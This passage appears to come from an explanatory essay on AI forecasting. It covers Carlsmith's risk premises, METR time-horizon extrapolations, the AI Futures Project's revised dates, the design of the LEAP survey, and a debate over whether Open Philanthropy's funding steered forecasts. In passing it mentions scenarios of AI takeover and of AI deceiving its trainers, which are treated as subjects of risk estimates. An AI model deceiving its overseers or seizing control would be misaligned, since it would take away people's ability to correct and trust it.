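| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. A reader could accept every row in the table as a reasonable guess, but small disagreements compound here too. Raising every probability by a fifth, with the last capped at 100%, gives 13.5%, more than double Carlsmith's figure, while lowering them all by a fifth gives 1.3%.

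Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in calculations like this the "multiple-stage fallacy". He thinks people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because they hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%. His favourite example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%.

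People also tend to forget that each step, if it happens, is evidence about whether the next one will. For example, there might be a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of five steps to disaster is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is easy to control, in which case each step is 30% likely. Before anyone knows which is true, each step looks 60% likely, and multiplying five of those gives 8%. The correct answer is almost 30%, because if the first few steps happen, AI is almost certainly hard to control, and the later steps are much more likely than they seemed at the start.

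Carlsmith's premises allow for this in principle, because each is conditional on the ones before it. But a person may not be able to really imagine the first four coming true before judging the fifth. The format can also raise estimates of risk. A pessimist who lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive will get a low chance of survival for the same reason. A sensible check is to merge some of the premises and estimate the merged version directly. If the answer changes, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

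The list still helps two people with different totals find the row where they disagree. Carlsmith's 5% doesn't cover catastrophes after 2070 or ones that people deliberately cause with obedient AI, so it isn't his total p(doom). He raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

### Extending METR's trend

By 2025 forecasters had a more direct measure of progress, called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software-related tasks and has AI systems attempt the same ones. AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline for each model. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. A model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model itself may take a different amount of time.

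On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Getting from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, so the forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon depends on how long a doubling takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives different doubling times depending on the year the trend starts.

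| Trend since | Doubling time | Days from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | About 300 | March 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | About 440 | July 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | About 665 | March 2028 |

All three rows use the same measurements. A forecaster who thinks something changed in 2024, such as the arrival of models trained to reason at length, will prefer the first row, while one who suspects a temporary spurt will prefer the last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* combines the two views. It puts the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies already devote a large share of their computing power to the kind of training behind the spurt.

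The choice of tasks matters about as much. METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the trend since 2023, while the new set gave 131. With the older figure, the work-month would arrive almost four months later. The models were unchanged, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5, a recent model, by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

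The required success rate also changes the forecast date. Few employers would give a month's work, about 167 hours, to someone who fails half the time. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that doubled every 131 days, it would reach 167 hours around the end of May 2028, ten months later than at 50%. The two horizons don't always grow at the same rate. *METR Benchmarking* (2026), by Metavert, reproduces METR figures in which the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose from 66 minutes to 70.

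A more basic problem with starting at 16 hours is that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this warning for its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval already ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That is about 3.5 doublings, slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to a work-month. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results are becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

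No newer measurement had resolved this by the autumn. On 6 October 2026, METR's data file still listed the 8 May update as its latest, according to Metavert. METR's November report on Anthropic was about a different quantity, the pace of development inside the company.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

To turn a time horizon into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide what horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project has made that decision more openly than most, and its regular updates show how changing the inputs changes the dates. Its main milestone for most of 2026 was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

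| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-ups and company revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

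The last row is for a more demanding milestone, so Lifland's forecast moved by more than the difference in dates. In August he expected an automated coder in 2030, and by November he expected something better than an automated coder in 2027.

The April revision came mainly from two changes, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets out. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4 in response to new data. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, based mostly on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6. By a rough calculation, going from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to three working years takes about 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old rate and 49 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces that to 43 months. The faster trend therefore shortens the forecast by about a year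 and a half, and the lower requirement shortens it by another six months.

His real forecast was earlier than this calculation suggests, because the project's model lets progress speed up over time. That assumption had already drawn the most serious criticism of the project's work.

#### The shape of the curve

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code behind the original *AI 2027* forecast. titotal is a pseudonymous computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI but does know how to check a simulation, and this one had only about 300 lines of code. The main target was "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, about 10% less in the model that titotal examined.

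This adjustment makes the forecast much less sensitive to the starting point. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only 45 months in total, so the model predicts that AI will reach any horizon the forecaster requires within that time. Going from 1 hour to about 2,000 hours takes 31 months. If today's AI had a horizon a thousand times shorter, under four seconds, reaching 2,000 hours would take 40 months. With steady 4.5-month doublings, the same handicap would add 45 months instead of 9.

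Some forecasters include this speed-up because an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an unlimited time horizon, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point before then. Moving from two-year tasks to four-year tasks may also require fewer new skills than moving from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones. These are reasonable arguments that the curve eventually bends upwards, but they don't show that it has started to bend, or by how much. titotal found little in the historical data to support the model's particular curve, and also objected that the model left out important variables and that its supposedly exponential alternative wasn't exponential.

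Lifland released a revised model before titotal published, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* accepts much of the critique but argues that titotal demands too close a match with past data in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* describes independently distrusting the superexponential curve and setting its probability to almost zero, but still sees value in having a model to alter. Members of the AI Futures Project similarly argued that a flawed model is better than none because people can see its assumptions and improve on them. The episode somewhat supports their argument, since titotal could hardly have criticized an unexplained hunch in such detail. The project later moved away from the method, however, which supports titotal's critique as well.

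#### From time horizons to speed-ups

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for this purpose. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree so strongly about the shape of the curve that their predictions differ enormously. Lifland and his colleagues now preferred to track uplift, which is how much faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 2 means programmers work twice as fast.

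Their simplest version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, so AI was adding 1 to a normal speed of 1. He estimated that this added speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. Changing any one of these numbers gives quite a different date.

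| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 | April 2030 |
| Added speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The most influential choice here is the forecaster's estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers today. The evidence ranges from almost no help to a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the help they get. METR thought its own figure was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower limit.

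He was encouraged that extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates when he used his own estimates. This is some evidence, but less than three independent methods would provide, because he chose the inputs to all three. He settled on five months as the doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher he respects. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift numbers.

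Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead reduced its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because it "feels too confident". Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes, as he had with the model for *AI 2027*. After these adjustments, Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. Their medians were a little over two years apart, so reporting only the medians would have hidden how much more uncertain Lifland was. The earlier *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also explains that its forecasters' overall views come only partly from modelling.

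The August update also clarified what the dates mean. Until then, the forecasters hadn't agreed whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They now forecast progress "as fast as is technically feasible", so a long government-imposed pause could make all their dates wrong without showing that they had misjudged the technology.

In November the project took account of METR's report by filtering runs of its existing model. Lifland and colleagues ran the model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by that month. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that had passed the first filter. Filtering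 is a legitimate way to learn from new data, but the new median depends on what the surviving runs happened to contain, and the model's makers had recently considered those runs far-fetched. Mowshowitz argues more broadly in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in the rate at which an exponential accelerates can shift its dates dramatically.

### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute collects people's judgements directly instead of building a model. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year survey. The panel's members include computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, weighted to resemble the US population. Participants answer a new set of questions each month and explain their reasoning. In *The Longitudinal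 Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations from the early rounds.

Their results also help explain why a single median can mislead. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median could be the same whether each expert gave a narrow range around a different date or all of them gave the same very wide range. In the first case, at least one expert is probably close to the truth and the task is to work out which, while in the second, no expert claims to know the date.

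LEAP's main advantage over ordinary surveys is that it asks the same people again. In an ordinary survey, a change in the average may only mean that different people replied. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their ratings slightly on average, the experts from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

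#### One question or three

A panel still depends on its questions. The institute's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The institute had asked something else. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
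- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

The institute asked the third question, summarised it in a footnote as the second, and reported the answer in the main text as if it had asked the first. Even a perfect reasoner would answer the three questions differently. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. She also thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her answer to the first question is 23%, but her answer to the second is 90% of 23% plus 20% of 77%, or about 36%.

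For the third question, suppose she expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% to choose it otherwise. Her best answer is the average of these, weighted by their chances, which is 35%, because the institute scores her by the square of her error. If it used the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

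The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading it. So the 23% could be a mixture of answers to all three questions, and nobody can now separate them. Yarrow Bouchard, who spotted the problem first, also objected that even the "slow" scenario had household robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, which many forecasters would call optimistic. People who expected less progress than that had no scenario to assign their probability to.

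The institute corrected its wording in response. Ezra Karger, one of the report's writers, defended asking about the panel. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score every forecast. A question about other people's votes also separates a stubborn expert's own view from what he expects his colleagues to say. Karger added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that an error in one of 18 questions didn't undermine the rest. Still, this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole, so other people were more likely to quote it than most of the others. titotal suggested asking experts directly what they believe and adding a separate question that the institute can score.

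#### What the panel's 2050 means

LEAP's AGI forecast from spring 2026 is also about the panel's future opinion, although this time the Forecasting Research Institute reported it that way. The institute asked for the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they will agree if they do. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that fell short in just one of these occupations would not qualify, however capable it was in the others.

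The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach such agreement. Assuming agreement, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that agreement ever comes, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, puts the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, not 50%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, with the chance passing 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. AI Futures' dates assume that nobody slows progress down, while LEAP's panellists had to allow for regulation, war and anything else that might intervene.

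The definitions don't explain much of the gap between the two. Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028, which is at least as high a bar for ability as LEAP's. Timing explains some of the gap, since LEAP's panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and METR's report on Anthropic. The panel's next rounds were on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers health and wealth.

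## Do funders steer what researchers forecast?

The Forecasting Research Institute has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson all worked for Open Philanthropy when they produced their best-known forecasts. One funder has therefore paid for the research behind much of what people believe about when AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. That doesn't show that the money changed anyone's forecast, since a funder may want to know the answer before it spends more.

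Money could affect forecasts by at least five routes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | How it would work | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The funder backs people who already share its views | Rejected applicants whose proposals were as good but whose forecasts differed |
| Commissioning | The funder pays for forecasts and chooses the question, the forecaster or which results to publicise | Paid-for forecasts that are closer to the funder's view than independent ones, or unwelcome results that it never published |
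| Shading | Researchers adjust what they say to protect their grants | A gap between someone's private and public forecasts, or a change when their funding changes |
| Deference | People adopt the funder's view because they respect its judgement | The funder's numbers spreading even among people who don't need its money |
| Signalling | Outsiders treat a grant as a sign of who is respectable | Grant decisions that depend on how the recipient looks to others |

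All five processes would produce a field in which researchers tend to agree with their funders. So would a sixth that involves no steering, in which funders get their views from researchers. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of steering, and most of the argument is about what other evidence there is.

### Where the money comes from

A funder can steer a field more easily if researchers have no other source of money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide to grant-makers, gives rough figures for eleven of them. The largest are below.

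| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

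On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied a little under three quarters of the 2025 total. Its share would fall to about 56% in 2026, even though its giving would more than double, because other donors' giving would grow faster.

Many of the figures are guesses. The $400 million counts only grants that Coefficient Giving has made public, and the forecast for Longview is double the money it moved in the first half of the year. Some money appears twice because Coefficient Giving also funds other grantmakers. The $1 billion is striking because Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 spending on all causes, including global health and farm animals, at just over that amount.

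The alternatives to Coefficient Giving differ in outlook and size. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his priorities include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and liability laws. A researcher who wants AI companies stopped might have a good chance of getting a grant there. But in 2025 the fund gave away less than a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving, and its average grant was about $390,000, compared with $1.8 million. Longview mostly advises other wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the success of a company whose dangers its grantees may be studying.

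The laboratories also pay for safety research by employing the people who do it. The bulletin leaves out this spending, so Coefficient Giving's share of all the money spent on AI safety must be smaller than its share of grants. These figures are of little use for understanding the years before ChatGPT, when there were fewer large donors, and people argue about those years most.

### Yudkowsky's charge

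In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December, Yudkowsky (2025) asked the people he had been criticising in private to show him where he was wrong. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly those at Oxford, had held bad timelines and bad estimates of the danger. He also believed that these views "were in control of funding" and that their holders had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

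His two examples were Cotra's 2020 model, whose median was about 30 years away, and Carlsmith's 5% risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to start from roughly those premises.

He also said he would change his mind if anyone who expected AGI in less than 30 years, or who put the chance of "utter AI ruin" above 10%, had held real power over a substantial amount of money before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He would also change it if Open Philanthropy had ever put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that staff had been free to disagree in meetings or on forums wouldn't count, because he thought organisations often tolerate dissent that they never act on.

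Yudkowsky also did not think it counted that Open Philanthropy had conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared this to a sinking ship on which one passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and a man in a more expensive suit announces that, in his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking within the week. In Yudkowsky's view, the man does harm by making the correct level of alarm look unreasonable.

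In the EA Forum discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he described Open Philanthropy's staff as very earnest people who underestimated how hard it is to keep their beliefs from being shaped by what pleases funders and friends. He wasn't accusing anyone of lying. On this account, the funder's staff drift towards opinions that won't earn them contemptuous looks, and their grants then spread those opinions through the field. He attributed the effect on grantees to a mixture of selection and shading, and said he had no particular estimate of how much each contributed.

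### A long median can still fund short timelines

In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one of several commenters with some knowledge of Open Philanthropy accepted most of the post's description. He had worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley while Open Philanthropy was funding it. He wrote that if you had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin would be reasonable. But he thought these beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research.

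He reasoned that grant-makers look for situations in which their money matters most. Suppose a grant-maker gives AI a 25% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 75% chance of arriving later. If it arrives early, few other people will have worked on safety, so she thinks a grant would do five times as much good. The early case then contributes 1.25 units of expected benefit (25% of 5) and the late case 0.75 (75% of 1). More than 60% of the benefit comes from a case she considers unlikely, so she will choose many of the same projects as someone who is sure that AI is coming soon.

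Another commenter went further, saying he thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had been aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than the ones Yudkowsky named, and that many staff had believed in those scenarios themselves. He had found Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time, and thought most of the people making the AI grants had higher estimates. He admitted that he wasn't sure how to measure what the money was "aimed at".

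This is a good argument about which projects to fund, but it is less convincing about how much to spend and how quickly. A foundation that expects AGI in 30 years has reason to save some money for later, when there will be more good researchers to fund. One that expects it in ten years has much less reason to wait and might also spend more on warning the public. The first commenter said he didn't know whether Open Philanthropy had been willing to do that, although he recalled few such projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

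#### The 10% that moved money

The best-documented reply concerned a May 2016 essay, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036. The commenter who cited the essay paraphrased it as a forecast of AGI, but Karnofsky had deliberately chosen a broader term. It could include an AI that greatly sped up science but was hopeless at other things.

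Karnofsky considered the 10% estimate "moderately robust" and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He said that without this belief, AI would probably still be one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but with lower priority. He made the same point about that year's plans in his companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This is unusually good evidence because he wrote it before the spending and long before anyone had a reason to defend it.

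However, the essay doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim about the median. Cotra's own forecast also gave early AI about a 10% chance, so Karnofsky could have accepted her whole distribution and acted exactly as he did. The essay shows that Open Philanthropy spent money on the possibility of early AI, but not that anyone in charge thought early AI was likely. Yudkowsky had already said that a 10% chance wouldn't count against his claim, so he and his critics were partly arguing about what it means for a belief to be "in control".

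Karnofsky also said in the essay that he had put more weight on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, than on surveys or trends. He called them close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and warned that they were junior and not a representative sample of researchers. If Open Philanthropy later agreed with people like these about timelines, they may have persuaded Karnofsky rather than the other way round.

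#### Who believed what before ChatGPT

Yudkowsky's claim about risk held up less well than his claim about dates. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. A reply that appears to be Karnofsky's own, in a later copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, confirms that he had held this view for most of the period in dispute. He was Open Philanthropy's executive director in 2016 and had as much power over its grants as anyone on its staff.

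A longstanding member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team has also written that, on his own reading of the arguments, he has thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under conditions close to today's would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he is less sure when he gives weight to other people's opinions. Both he and Karnofsky describe their earlier beliefs partly from memory, but Karnofsky's 2022 statement is a dated record. Yudkowsky replied that such a statement was no help on a sinking ship. His reply criticizes how Karnofsky spoke, but doesn't support the claim that people who put the chance of ruin below 10% were in control.

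There is weaker evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy forecast early dates before ChatGPT. An engineer who had worked on Davidson's model said that its basic argument had been in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, and that a nearly final version of the report was ready well before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy published the report two months after ChatGPT, which could look like waiting until short timelines were respectable, but other commenters thought two months was far too short for a large organisation to reverse its policy, revise a long report and get it approved. Cotra had also shortened her own median timeline in the summer of 2022. Neither the early work on the report nor Cotra's change shows that someone with short timelines controlled a budget, which was one of the things Yudkowsky had asked for.

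Yudkowsky was probably wrong to include Oxford. In 2017, one commenter had asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre there, to each draw a probability curve for the arrival of AGI without seeing the others' curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle of the group was 2034, 17 years away. Bostrom didn't take part, and eight people is a small sample. But their forecasts were much earlier than Yudkowsky had claimed, and they made them in private, where they had less reason to please anyone.

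#### Did staff hide their views?

At least one member of Open Philanthropy's staff has withheld their views so that grantees wouldn't fit their opinions to the funder's. The commenter from Russell's centre had asked this person what they believed about some question, and they declined to answer. He found this frustrating and argued that his colleagues were too opinionated for the answer to influence them.

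One refusal doesn't establish that there was a policy, and it appears to conflict with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling him which two reports would decide MIRI's chances. Both memories could be accurate, since the organisation had many staff and changed over time. Silence would also have had limited effect after Open Philanthropy published long reports by Cotra and Carlsmith, because a grantee who wanted to know what the funder thought could read them and might give them more weight than the funder did.

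People close to the funder may have had another reason for silence. Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts took short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so publicly, because they feared that others would hear only that AI was important and rush to build it. If that was common, public forecasts from the time may have given longer timelines than private ones, even if no researcher changed a forecast to win a grant.

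The most useful evidence would be the applications Open Philanthropy rejected and its reasons, but neither side produced it. Without it, Yudkowsky has fairly summarised the organisation's typical timeline but hasn't shown that this timeline determined which grants it made. His critics have shown that less typical beliefs also influenced funding, though not how much. Nearly everyone in the exchange had a stake in it. Yudkowsky founded an institute that had received less funding than it hoped for, and some of those who disagreed with him had worked with Open Philanthropy or on projects it funded.

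### The MIRI grants

One commenter in the dispute had heard a rumour that academics told Open Philanthropy that MIRI's researchers were cranks, and that Open Philanthropy then kept its distance to protect its own credibility. The commenter thought the 2016 grant to MIRI supported this, because Open Philanthropy could have given anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure "for signaling reasons".

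The public explanation of the grant supports part of this. Open Philanthropy wrote that a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". So signalling did help to decide the amount. But $500,000 was a middling choice within that range, and Open Philanthropy decided against $1.5 million mainly because it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. "Signal our attitude" may also mean only that it wanted the size of the grant to match its opinion.

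Open Philanthropy based that opinion on a review of five recent results chosen by MIRI. At least two of its technical advisers read each of the four results that had been written up, eight outside academics reviewed four of the five between them, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the results, taken together, were comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it was making progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion.

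Two other passages in the explanation are relevant to Yudkowsky's charge. The advisers agreed strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems. So Open Philanthropy was already judging research by whether it would be useful on a short timeline, and MIRI did poorly by that standard. MIRI also gave an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents. Open Philanthropy counted this in MIRI's favour because it thought the field benefited from having some people look for ways standard approaches could fail.

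Reputation also mattered. Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it. This concern resembles the one in the rumour, but it is about the reputation of the whole subject, not only the funder's.

The $500,000 was still the largest grant in MIRI's history, according to MIRI (2016), and it amounted to at least a quarter of the institute's projected spending that year. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and again attributed the small size of the first grant to doubts about the research (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). It later added about $2.65 million over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*).

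MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic in 2020 while still receiving this money, so the grants evidently didn't move their forecasts towards the funder's. But MIRI is a poor test of whether researchers in general adjust their forecasts to suit funders, because Yudkowsky had held unpopular opinions for two decades and had other donors. A new researcher whose salary depends on one grant has more to lose, and nobody in the dispute offered evidence about people in that position.

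### Paying for disagreement

A funder worried about hearing only agreement can pay for criticism. Open Philanthropy launched the AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 to gather new considerations that could change its views on AI timelines or catastrophic risk. The contest received 135 entries. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* puts the total prize money at $225,000, and Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winning entries.

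| Winner | Prize | Subject of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly become capable and misaligned |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI that deceives its trainers is less than 1% likely by default |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Estimating the chance of a takeover from comparable past events |
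| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | How uncertainty about the inputs affects estimates of AI risk |

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for its report on a 2022 tournament. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. He also disclosed that Open Philanthropy hadn't specifically funded the tournament, but that in December 2022, two months after it ended, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later work.

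Yudkowsky sees the contest as evidence for his side. He says all the money predictably went to people arguing for later dates and lower risk, when the mistake lay in the other direction. He compares those arguments to telling a dictatorship that it needs two Stalins, which sounds daring but pushes the listener further the way they already lean.

In the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), Schukraft agreed that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, but he found this unsurprising because the contest was looking for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views. That explains why the winners disagreed with Open Philanthropy, but not why none of them thought it underestimated the risk.

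How suspicious it looks that all six winners were sceptics depends on the entries that lost. If good entries were equally likely to come from either side, the chance of this result would be 1 in 64. If 80% of the good entries were sceptical, it would be about 26%. The judges were also looking for new considerations and had been reading arguments for high risk for years, so sceptical entries may have been more likely to offer them something new. Sorting the 135 entries by direction and comparing the proportion of each kind that did well would settle much of this.

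Schukraft said the contest's winning entries, taken together, hadn't moved the judges' views very much. He also asked other researchers not to treat the winners as a guide to Open Philanthropy's tastes, which suggests he expected some of them to try.

#### What the superforecasters were paid to believe

Yudkowsky suspects that the same pressure affected the superforecasters. He argues that a funder can hire people with a reputation for accuracy and get the complacent forecasts it wants. One commenter replied that superforecasters who wanted to please the funder would have given earlier dates and higher risks than they did. In 2022 they expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted in her report that one would cost $1 billion by 2025. They also thought AI catastrophe much less likely than Open Philanthropy's staff did.

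Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy might have implicitly conveyed that it welcomed forecasts less alarming than its own. This is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to test. If both agreement with the funder and reassuring disagreement can be attributed to its influence, only a forecast more alarming than the funder's own could count as independent. The simpler explanation is that the superforecasters believed what they said. Open Philanthropy also hadn't specifically funded that tournament, as Schukraft disclosed.

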